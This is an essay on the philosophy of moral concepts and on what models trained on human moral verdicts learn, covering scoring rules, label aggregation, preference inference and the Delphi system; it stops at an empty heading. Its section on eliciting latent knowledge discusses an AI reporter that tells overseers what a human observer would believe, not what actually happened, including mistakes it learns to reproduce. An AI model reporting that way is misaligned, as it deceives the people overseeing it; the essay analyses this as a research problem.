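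Tiefensee mentions a view on which "just" lies somewhere between the thick and thin extremes, and "unfair" presumably does too. So the thought experiment about the town that says it isn't unfair to overcharge travelers gives less reason to think that the townspeople mean what we mean by "unfair" than it would if the word were "wrong". But we can also ask them whether a shopkeeper may overcharge travelers. If they say that it is wrong but that "unfair" isn't the word for it, then "unfair" probably works in their town as "unneighborly" does in ours. If they say that there is nothing wrong with it, they disagree with us about wrongness, whatever they mean by "unfair", and the narrower reading of that word doesn't show that they aren't mistaken.

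### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

Children learn moral words partly by hearing other people apply them to particular acts. John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) began a dispute about how children go on to apply those words to new acts.

McDowell accepted that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Even so, he argued, if we listed many cruel acts and described each without moral vocabulary, there might be no way, in that vocabulary, "of grouping just such items together". Someone who had only the descriptions, and didn't understand "cruel", might not be able to see why these acts belong on the list or which others to add.

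Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness". Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, takes it to be the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to share no real similarity that can be stated in non-evaluative terms we can understand independently. The word "real" excludes trivial similarities such as being one of the acts on the list. Väyrynen points out that McDowell gave no positive argument for shapelessness and claimed only to remove a prejudice against it.

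Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with an example of how descriptive information guides moral judgment. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first judgment. According to Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, their case against shapelessness has two parts, which together run roughly like this:

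1. After finitely many examples, people can apply "wrong" correctly to acts they have never come across.
2. The best explanation is that they have latched on to something the wrong acts have in common.
3. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects.
4. So wrong acts must have something in common in non-moral respects, or it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently to them and to nothing else.

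What they have in common might be very complicated. Wittgenstein observed that no single feature seems to unite all games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that even games share a disjunctive feature. If some games have feature F₁, others F₂, and the rest F₃, then every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu objects that some disjunctions are too trivial to matter, since all stealings and killings share the feature of being either a stealing or a killing. The pattern is of interest only if a learner could pick it up from some of the cases and use it to sort the rest.

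### The particularist reply

Moral particularists doubt that morality depends on principles that connect non-moral features with moral ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version is that there may be some moral principles, but good moral judgment doesn't depend on having them. Tsu uses "particularism" for a stronger view that includes shapelessness, and collects several replies in its defense.

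Jay Garfield replies that a pattern has to be fairly short and clear for people with ordinary minds to learn it, and nobody has managed to state one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that we use patterns we can't state. This is plausible, since most people recognize their friends' faces without being able to describe them. But they would still have to explain how people learn something so complicated.

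Other replies come from psychology and logic. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than checking for a feature all birds share. John Horty explains competence with a concept in terms of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Moral judgments about broken promises seem to change in much the same way.

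These theories count against the claim that a learner must find one feature common to every case, but they don't obviously support shapelessness. A program could measure how closely an animal resembles a robin in size, beak and feathers, and use this to sort new animals without already having the concept of a bird. A list of defaults and exceptions could also be stated in non-moral terms. If moral concepts worked in either way, there would be a pattern for a learner to find, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim, though not the kind of pattern they describe.

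McDowell thinks people are competent with a moral concept because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including a sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and what is similar to what. They group acts because of how the acts strike them. Tsu's example is a Chinese man, well past middle age, who puts on a colorful costume and dances for his elderly parents. Someone who grew up in China may see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why they count as pious, and so might not know what else would count.

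Jackson, Pettit and Smith would point out that the foreigner could learn, perhaps by living in China for ten years. McDowell can agree, because by then she might have come to share the local outlook. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith think she has found a pattern in the acts, while McDowell thinks she may have learned to respond as her neighbors do.

Tsu also challenges the premise that people couldn't apply one word consistently to a set of dissimilar things. We apply "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that differ in structure and chemical composition. The example is less helpful than it seems, because a disjunction of only two minerals is easy to learn. Tsu's more important point is that any claim about similarity presupposes a way of measuring it. Jadeite and nephrite are very different by a chemist's measure but might be similar by a jeweler's.

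### A learner with only descriptions and labels

The two sides should expect different things from a learner that has no sense of outrage or humor and sees only descriptions of acts with the labels people gave them. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern is in the non-moral facts, and enough varied examples might allow the learner to find it and classify acts unlike any it had seen. (How many examples it would need is a question for statistical learning theory.) McDowell's view suggests that the learner might do well on familiar kinds of acts but go wrong on new ones, where people who share the outlook see a connection that the descriptions don't reveal.

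Neither prediction is strict. McDowell said only that there need not be a non-moral pattern, so there could still be one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern may be enormously complex, so a learner could fail to find it because it had too few examples. A good test would also need descriptions without moral content, which are hard to write. "He betrayed his brother" and "she bullied the new girl" already contain much of the verdict. A learner that succeeded with descriptions like these two would show that it could get from thick concepts to thin ones, which McDowell never denied.

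Even a clear success would not resolve the case of the town, because the townspeople's verdicts about travelers are part of the pattern in their labels. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument starts from people who apply a word correctly, so it gives no reason to think that a pattern in people's verdicts is the pattern in the acts to which the word truly applies. Blackburn made a related point, quoted by Väyrynen, that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused", since understanding moral words doesn't supply the standards people use to reach moral conclusions from natural facts.

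Shapelessness is also probably not unique to moral concepts. Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative words may be shapeless in the same sense. The creatures that feel pain may have nothing in common that we could state without psychological vocabulary, and philosophers of mind aren't especially troubled by this. Shapelessness may matter more to a particular theory of thick concepts. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks such concepts can't be reduced to simpler ones has to accept both shapelessness and particularism.

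### Natural candidates for meaning

If neither people's verdicts nor a pattern in them settles what a word refers to, perhaps facts about the world help settle it. David Lewis proposed this in 1983 as an answer to Kripke's skeptic. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really resemble one another and the properties appear in the laws of nature. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Green is much less natural, but more so than grue. On Lewis's view, when several candidates fit the way people use a word, it refers to the most natural of them. Addition isn't perfectly natural either, but it is more natural than its rival, quaddition, because "quadding is worse by a disjunction".

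Boghossian objects that he sees no single notion of naturalness that applies to both properties and mathematical functions. The idea that green things resemble one another is at least familiar, but it is less clear what it would mean for the pairs of numbers that addition relates to their sums to be alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ruth knows what she means by "+" without working it out from facts about naturalness. Lewis could answer that such facts might fix what she means without her consulting them, but he would still need to explain why she is normally the authority on what she means.

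James Shaw has recently defended a version that doesn't rely on Lewis's metaphysics. He says we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way of continuing from the clearly good answers. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, which may avoid Boghossian's objection, since people do call number series regular.

Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, extended Lewis's idea to moral words in response to Moral Twin Earth. If one moral property is far more natural than its rivals, "wrong" might refer to it on both planets, even though the inhabitants apply the word differently. A realist could then explain why they disagree and how everyone on one planet could be mistaken. But naturalness has to outweigh a poor fit with how people on at least one planet use the word, whereas for "+" it only had to decide between candidates that fit Ruth's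 answers equally well.

Naturalness in the physicist's sense won't do this. Any definition of wrongness in terms of charge and mass would be hopelessly long, and if McDowell is right, there may be no such definition. One could instead say that a property counts as natural because of its role in any serious subject, as being a gene does in biology, and that ethics is such a subject. But then Boghossian's objection would be harder to answer, because a single notion of naturalness would have to cover charge, addition and wrongness.

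### "Unfair" and "unfair-to-insiders"

If naturalness is a matter of resemblance, unfair-to-insiders is at least as natural a concept as unfair. It looks more complex, since an act is unfair-to-insiders if and only if it is unfair and its victim is an insider. But this definition adds a conjunction, whereas quaddition was less natural than addition because of a disjunction. Adding a conjunction doesn't make the things a concept covers less alike. Vixens are female foxes, and they resemble one another at least as much as foxes in general do. Likewise, acts that are unfair to insiders share everything that unfair acts share, and their victims are all insiders.

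The length of a definition doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who began with the words "unfair-to-insiders" and "unfair-to-outsiders" would have to define "unfair" as "unfair-to-insiders or unfair-to-outsiders", so "unfair" would have the longer, disjunctive definition. Lewis would say that naturalness doesn't depend on which words we start with. That is reasonable, but we then need some other reason to think that unfairness is more basic.

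Explanation might provide a reason to prefer a concept that covers cheating anyone over one that covers only cheating neighbors. Travelers who discover that a shopkeeper has overcharged them feel resentful, warn their friends and shop elsewhere, much as neighbors do, and it is simpler to explain both reactions by one property than by two. But the narrower concept would be more useful to a sociologist who wanted to know why some shopkeepers in the town lose their good name and others don't, because the townspeople scold only those who cheat their neighbors.

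The most persuasive reason for preferring unfair is moral. Where a victim comes from makes no difference to whether overcharging wrongs him, so a concept that excludes travelers is arbitrary. This is surely true, but the townspeople deny it. A realist can reply that they might be wrong, and that if they are, their word may refer to unfairness even if they never find out. But an outsider would still have to decide whether the townspeople are right about travelers before using naturalness to decide what they mean.

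## What a predictor of verdicts learns in theory

Researchers who build a verdict predictor don't have to decide whether the townspeople are right about travelers. Without training a model, we can work out what an ideal version of their procedure would produce.

### The target of training

The usual measure is log loss, which is the negative of the sum of log probabilities that Talat and colleagues wrote down, so lower is better.

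Suppose that a share *a* of the judges call some act "unfair" and the rest call it "fine", and that the model gives "unfair" the probability *q*. Its average loss on that act is

L(q) = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (1 − a)/(1 − q) − a/q. It is negative when q is below a, zero when they are equal, and positive when q is above a, so the loss is lowest at q = a. If 80 percent of the judges say "unfair", the model minimizes its loss by giving "unfair" a probability of 0.8. If the model gives zero probability to even one label that occurs, the loss is infinite (*Classifier Calibration*, 2021).

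Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Meteorologists developed such rules so that a forecaster could not improve her score by announcing a probability she didn't believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theorem for data made up of cases and labels. The expected loss is lowest if and only if, for practically every case, the model's probabilities match the distribution of labels for cases with that description. For example, if the judges had chosen between two labels by tossing fair coins, the ideal model would give each label a probability of 0.5 in every case.

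This result applies to a model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit them. Real data sets may contain only a few labels for each case, so the model has to generalize from similar cases and may blur distinctions that the judges made. A model that had seen very few travelers might treat them better than the town does because it hadn't yet learned to treat them differently, but with more data it would learn to.

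### Neighbors and travelers

Suppose that every act in the data is a case of overcharging, that all these acts are unfair, and that "unfair" means in the town what it means elsewhere. When the victim is a neighbor, each judge has a 10 percent chance of saying "fine" through haste or misreading, independently of the others. When the victim is a traveler, 70 percent of the judges say "fine". (The town is less uniform here than it was before.)

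An ideal model gives "unfair" a probability of 0.9 for neighbors and 0.3 for travelers, which are the best predictions of what a randomly chosen judge will say. Every act was unfair, so both numbers are too low as estimates of whether the act was unfair. But a model with better estimates would score worse. If it gave 0.9 for travelers too, its average loss on them would rise from 0.61 to 1.64. If it gave 0.99, that loss would be 3.23.

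People who use the model will often want an answer rather than a probability, so they take the likelier answer. For neighbors that is always "unfair", so the slips disappear and the model is more reliable than any of the judges whose verdicts it was trained on. For travelers it is always "fine", even though only 70 percent of the judges leaned that way, and the 30 percent who were right no longer affect the output. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a measure cannot distinguish probabilities on the same side of a threshold if it depends only on which side they fall. The answer is "fine" whether the probability of "unfair" is 0.3 or 0.01, although 0.3 reflects a large dissenting minority.

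Researchers can also pool verdicts before training, for example by asking eleven judges about each case and keeping the majority's answer. If each judge errs with probability e, the majority is wrong when at least six of them err:

P(majority wrong) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) eᵏ (1 − e)¹¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. With e = 0.1 the sum is about 0.0003, and with e = 0.7 it is about 0.92.

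| Source of the verdict | Errors about neighbors | Errors about travelers | Errors overall, if half the victims are travelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Majority of eleven judges | 0.03% | 92% | 46% |
| Likelier answer of an ideal model | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Pooling removes the independent errors but makes the shared one worse, so whether the total error rate rises or falls depends on the mix of cases. If only one victim in ten were a traveler, a single judge would be wrong 16 percent of the time and the majority only about 9 percent, so pooling would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the average. Scoring models against the majority labels would be even more misleading. On travelers, the ideal model's more likely answer would match about 92 percent of those labels, while a model that correctly called every act unfair would match 8 percent.

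The figures 0.9 and 0.3 assume that the descriptions mention where the victim comes from. Researchers could delete that detail after the judges had answered. With equal numbers of neighbors and travelers, the model would then learn 0.6 for every case, so its likelier answer would always be "unfair", which is correct. This is partly luck, since with more than two thirds travelers its likelier answer would always be "fine". Deleting the detail also relies on the researchers' belief that a victim's origin is irrelevant to fairness. If they did the same with verdicts about what is "unneighborly", they would delete information needed to apply the word correctly.

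### Estimating the truth from the labels alone

Majority voting gives every judge the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's reliability without an answer key. They addressed measurement errors in medical records, where nobody has the patient's true response to check against.

Their model treats the true label of each case as a hidden variable. With two possible labels, let π be the share of cases that are truly unfair. Each judge has her own chance of saying "unfair" when the act is unfair, and her own chance of saying it when the act is fine. The probability of a particular set of answers to one case is then

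π × (product over judges of P(answer | truly unfair)) + (1 − π) × (product over judges of P(answer | truly fine))

The method looks for the values that make all the recorded answers as probable as possible. It goes roughly like this:

1. Guess the label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's answers with the guesses to estimate her error rates.
3. Use those rates to recompute how probable each label is for each case, relying more on the judges who now seem reliable.
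4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If one worker answers at random, her answers will be unrelated to anyone else's, and the method will give them almost no weight. This is why researchers who pay strangers for labels have used the method widely.

Inferring the true labels from judges' answers depends on strong assumptions. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), these are that each judge behaves consistently, that judges' errors are independent given the true label, and that a judge's answer depends on a case only through that label. Under these assumptions, a judge can't be more likely to err about some unfair acts than about others. Researchers usually also assume that judges do better than chance, either individually or on average, as *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) explains. Otherwise one could swap "unfair"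 and "fine" in all the hidden labels, adjust the error rates to match, and fit the answers equally well.

The town violates the assumptions about errors. All the acts are unfair, but judges err far more often when the victim is a traveler. If half the victims are travelers, a judge says "fine" in 40 percent of cases. But if one judge says "fine" about a case, the chance that another will too is 62.5 percent, because the victim is probably a traveler.

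With eleven judges, the cases fall into two clusters. In one, about ten judges say "unfair", and in the other, about three do. Within each cluster the verdicts are independent, as the model requires. The method can therefore fit the data perfectly by treating the clusters as the true labels, which makes half the acts unfair and half fine. By these labels, the judges are right 90 percent of the time about unfair acts and 70 percent about fine ones, so they meet the requirement of doing better than chance. The people who said that overcharging a traveler was unfair are counted as mistaken.

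The correct hypothesis, that every act was unfair, fits the votes poorly under the same assumptions. Each judge would need a constant error rate of 40 percent, so a typical case would get six or seven votes for "unfair", and few cases do. Suppose a twelfth judge has no bias and calls 90 percent of acts unfair whoever the victim is. The method would estimate that she is wrong about 90 percent of the acts it classes as fine. Torrance (1994) found in a study of medical tests that when some observers make dependent errors, the method usually underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of any independent observers.

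Comparisons with real answer keys show how large the effect can be. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The registrar's records showed that 26.2 percent of those who had received a D or an F denied it on the most direct question. A model of the same general kind as Dawid and Skene's, using only the answers, estimated 2.1 percent. Presumably people who had forgotten a bad grade, or were ashamed of it, denied it more than once. Spencer explains the underestimate with a 1988 result by John Uebersax. Under widely applicable conditions, these models in effect construct whichever hidden class makes the estimated error rates smallest, which may not be the true one.

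An answer key would solve the problem, even if it covered only a sample of cases. Without one, analysts can add terms to the model for correlated errors. But Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that with few tests, these terms leave too little information in the data for a unique estimate. Analysts also need to know which tests share errors, ideally from understanding how the tests work, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. A registrar's records can serve as the answer key for bad grades, but no office keeps such records for unfairness. To know which judges share an error about travelers, a researcher must already have decided that it is an error.

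It can also be unclear what an answer key should record. Spencer's other examples include criminal trials, where researchers have estimated how often judges and juries get the verdict wrong. Suppose a defendant committed the burglary but the prosecution failed to prove it. The hidden label is "guilty" if it stands for what he did and "not guilty" if it stands for what the law requires on that evidence. The verdicts alone don't show which of these the model is estimating.

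### Two accounts with the same likelihood

The town's verdicts are ambiguous in a similar way. Call the reading on which the townspeople share an error the partiality account, and the reading on which their word means unfair-to-insiders the narrow-concept account. The likelihood of an account is the probability it gives to the recorded verdicts. It is easy to show that these two accounts have the same likelihood:

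1. The likelihood of an account is the product, over all the recorded verdicts, of the probability it gives to each one.
2. A concept alone doesn't predict a verdict. An account needs both a claim about whether the concept applies to the act and an error rate for acts of that kind.
3. For neighbors, both accounts hold that the word applies and that judges slip 10 percent of the time. Both give "unfair" a probability of 0.9.
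4. For travelers, the partiality account holds that the word applies and that judges wrongly withhold it 70 percent of the time. The narrow-concept account holds that the word doesn't apply and that judges wrongly use it 30 percent of the time. Both give "unfair" a probability of 0.3.
5. Every factor in the product is therefore the same, and so is the product, whatever the data and however many judges supplied them.

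If everyone in a town always calls overcharging a traveler "fine," the narrow-concept account requires no errors and the partiality account requires an error rate of 100 percent for travelers, but the verdicts are still equally likely under both.

The same trick works for any concept. Let f(x) be the share of judges who say "unfair" about case x. If we set the error rate at 1 − f(x) wherever the concept applies and at f(x) wherever it doesn't, the account will fit the verdicts perfectly. For example, one could claim that "unfair" means purple in the town, and that the townspeople are very bad at recognizing purple things. The verdicts don't count against this claim. It seems absurd because we don't think people make mistakes like that.

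By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally probable on two accounts doesn't change their relative probability, so a reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere. Always preferring the account with fewer errors would make it impossible for a community to be mostly wrong about any recognizable kind of case, which is the error problem that Kripke raised for dispositions. Here it would favor the narrow-concept account, on which people are wrong about travelers 30 percent of the time instead of 70. Dawid and Skene's assumptions favor the same account for a related reason. They require a constant error rate for all acts with the same true label, and only the narrow-concept account has one.

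A psychologist might instead have evidence from other subjects that people everywhere favor their own group, which would make the partiality account more plausible. It might also become more plausible if the townspeople blushed when a traveler asked why they scold only those who cheat neighbors. Both kinds of evidence come from outside the recorded verdicts, and both need interpreting. For example, people sometimes blush when a stranger questions a custom they see nothing wrong with.

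### Values and errors in behavior

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes what people do and tries to infer what they want. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, but researchers often assume that the mistakes are only random. A program built on this assumption will mistake a repeated error for a preference, much as Dawid and Skene's method mistakes a shared error for the truth.

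Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could infer a person's goals and her irrationality together. They use three mathematical objects to describe a person. Her reward function R gives every action in every situation a number for how much she values it. Her policy π gives the action she takes in each situation. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her skill, biases and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behavior if p(R) = π.

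Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy she actually follows. Observing her more doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the program has been told what she would do in every situation.

Take a woman who smokes every day and says she would like to stop. Her behavior, including what she says, fits all of these descriptions:

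| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health, and also the pleasure of smoking | Gives too much weight to the next cigarette |
| Nothing at all | Performs these actions whatever she wants |
| To perform exactly the actions she performs | Always does what she wants most |
| To avoid exactly the actions she performs | Always does what she wants least |

Only the first row is sensible. A statistician would normally exclude the others by preferring simpler hypotheses, as scientists do when many curves fit the same points. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue as follows:

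1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the silly pairs can be computed from the policy with a few extra lines of code. So they are all close to the minimum.
3. A sensible pair contains information that the policy doesn't, such as how far each choice falls short of what she really values. So it is probably more complex than the silly ones.
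4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. So for every sensible pair there is another, about equally simple, on which she wants the opposite.

The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to specify how strong the influence was, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, so that the shortest description of the policy includes them, the sensible pair would only be as simple as the silly ones, because the other steps still hold.

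Another objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible program. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which applying a function or reversing a sign takes only a few lines. Anyone who designed a language to favor the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that was.

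Simplicity doesn't help in the town example either. The partiality account puts the restriction to insiders in its description of the townspeople's bias, and the narrow-concept account puts it in its description of their concept, so neither account is noticeably shorter than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, by which they mean assumptions about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behavior, not a semantic ought. They point out that people constantly judge one another's irrationality and often agree, and infer that people must share such assumptions. This is reassuring about smokers but less so about the town, where the people who share assumptions may also share the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the search is hopeless, since a few weak assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from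 data.

### What is so and what a human would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) discusses a related choice between two things a model might learn. In its example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences of actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake without changing how the camera's picture looks. To predict that picture accurately, the model may have to represent the theft internally, even though nobody watching the screen could detect it.

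The engineers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. A direct translator reports the information about the diamond in the predictor's state. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would conclude. If the people who labeled the easy cases made no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the engineers most need a correct answer.

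If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, because they consider the problem hard enough with perfect labels. But a verdict predictor is normally trained on labels that contain mistakes. In the town, training would heavily penalize a reporter for calling the overcharging of travelers unfair.

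Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system robustly capable if it scores as well as possible on the training measure however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a learner can predict, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. The town's mistakes are predictable because they depend on where the victim comes from. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. A method with some reason to favor honest systems would avoid this risk.

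Such a method has been hard to find. The Alignment Research Center, where the problem originated, held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes, but its *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to every main family of ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the camera picture stays the same, as a direct translator's would. A human simulator could pass this test by varying its answers at random wherever a human would be unsure.

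Better labels are the most obvious way to separate the two reporters. The engineers need cases in which they know the answer but someone watching the video would get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observers would do badly on these cases. But a reporter that simulates a much more thorough human, who checks every trick the operator might have thought of, would do well on them and could still fail on a trick that no human would understand.

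*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that simple tests of a model's internal state can often recover a correct answer when the output is wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to train a model on evaluations of varying quality, tell it how good each one is, and then ask how an ideal evaluator would respond. The engineers could rank evaluators of the vault by how much they can see, but to rank judges of unfairness, they would need to know what makes one judge more competent than another.

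The vault is also an easier case for a more basic reason. The observers go wrong because the camera hides something, and they would correct themselves if they could walk in and examine the diamond. The town's judges already know what the shopkeeper charged, what the goods were worth and where the victim came from, so observing more would not change their minds.

Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to questions with clear answers about the physical world, and Friedl and colleagues assume that each question refers unambiguously to something in a language that the system and its developers share. "Is the diamond still there?" meets this condition, but "Was that unfair?" may not when asked in the town. If the townspeople's word means unfair, a direct translator should report that overcharging a traveler was unfair, while a human simulator will usually report that it was fine. If the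 word means unfair-to-insiders, the direct translator should also report that it was fine, so the two reporters agree on these cases.

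## What trained systems have learned from verdicts

In theory, an ideal verdict predictor reproduces its judges' shared errors exactly. Real systems train on fewer cases, and most have learned from a great deal of other text before they train on verdicts. They could therefore make fewer errors than their judges, or errors that none of the judges made.

### Delphi

Delphi became well known soon after its release in 2021, partly because anyone could ask it for a moral judgment on a public website. Jiang and colleagues started with a version of a Google language model already trained to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, from helping a friend to mowing the lawn late at night.

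The judges were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from one earlier collection of everyday social rules, and the rest from three others, including ETHICS. The total is larger than the number of judgments people made, because the researchers generated new entries from old ones. For example, they turned the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others into the claim that it is rude to do so, and added that claim with the answer "no". They also attached background details to acts and turned statements into questions. One worker's mistake could therefore enter the data several times, and the copies wouldn't cancel each other out.

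The 92.8 percent agreement figure comes from 1,000 held-out cases. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and the majority decided. The original judges also came from Mechanical Turk, so the figure is good evidence that Delphi predicts the judgments of people like them. But as in the town, agreement doesn't show whether the judges share an error or have a different concept.

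Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general-purpose language models. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent and GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5 percent, and they concluded that such models had only a limited moral sense. The comparison is now dated, and it was never quite fair, because GPT-4 saw no examples of the judgments it had to match. Just 30 examples raised GPT-3's score to 82.8 percent, so much of the gap may have arisen because the models were unfamiliar with these judges and their way of answering. Delphi reached 86.9 percent on held-out cases with only a thousandth of its training examples, compared with 93.2 percent with all of them, so it had apparently learned most of what it needed from the text it was trained on earlier.

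Delphi was more impressive at handling context. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 such situations, with contexts of varying complexity. When they added a context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as the participants' verdicts, and in 74.5 percent of cases it also moved by the same amount. Jackson, Pettit and Smith described this sort of adjustment in their example of the broken promise. But it doesn't settle their dispute with McDowell, because Delphi had first learned from text by people who share a moral outlook and describe acts in that outlook's terms.

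### How the researchers found Delphi's mistakes

Some of Delphi's mistakes can't have come from the judges, because hardly anyone would make them. For example, Delphi could misjudge an atrocity when the question attached an attractive result to it, as in "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

Other mistakes probably did come from the data. To look for them, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the prompts overall, and with about 6 percent of those about economic position, such as being poor or homeless. It never disagreed with prompts about gender or sexual orientation.

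The researchers could find these errors only by assuming that everyone has all of these rights. That is a good assumption, but a difference in meaning could still look like a mistake. "Homeless people have the right to equal pay" might be a claim about how they are actually treated, which is sometimes false. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell from 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Most of the apparent bias therefore depended on how Delphi had learned to treat the words "have the right".

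The researchers tried two ways to repair Delphi. In the first, crowdworkers judged about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race and gender. Further training on these judgments lowered the disagreement rate from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. The researchers chose the topics but the workers supplied the verdicts, so this method helps only where the workers judge well and the original data had too few examples. The second repair combined Delphi's predictions with rules such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on difficult questions from the website but lowered it by 2 percent on the Norm Bank. If the Norm Bank's labels are right, the rules made Delphi's judgments there worse, but a rule that corrected an error Delphi shared with the labels would also lower its score.

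### The argument with Delphi's critics

Talat and colleagues had already argued that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied its data. In a later version of the critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) also question what the labels mean. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad". That is sensible advice, but nobody thinks the drinker has wronged anyone. Its verdict on drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" for both Mormons and pregnant women. If the data mix morality with medicine and religious rules, the word "bad" may not express a single concept that a model could acquire.

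Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi confuses describing people's morality with prescribing one. Jiang and colleagues present it as a description, but they reply that giving a moral verdict is a normative act in any context. This claim is too strong for verdict predictors in general, because someone who forecasts that most people would condemn an act hasn't condemned it. But it is a fair complaint about Delphi, which gives its verdicts without the words "most people would say".

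In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues decline to endorse the labels and say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also accept that a model trained on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices, and they propose correcting these with general principles, an idea they take from John Rawls. This concedes a good deal to their critics, but the same paper reports using Delphi to detect hate speech and to steer a story-writing program toward more acceptable sentences. Both uses rely on Delphi's verdicts being roughly right.

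Talat and colleagues also attack averaging. At a famous contest, visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Morality has no single verifiable answer, they argue, so treating it the same way is a category error. But one can reject averaging without taking a view on whether there are moral facts. The average worked for the ox because the visitors' errors were largely independent, and it would have failed if they had shared an error. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in parts of Europe. They call the resulting discrimination unethical, and it is hard to see how they could call the majority mistaken if there were no moral facts.

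### Biases that training added

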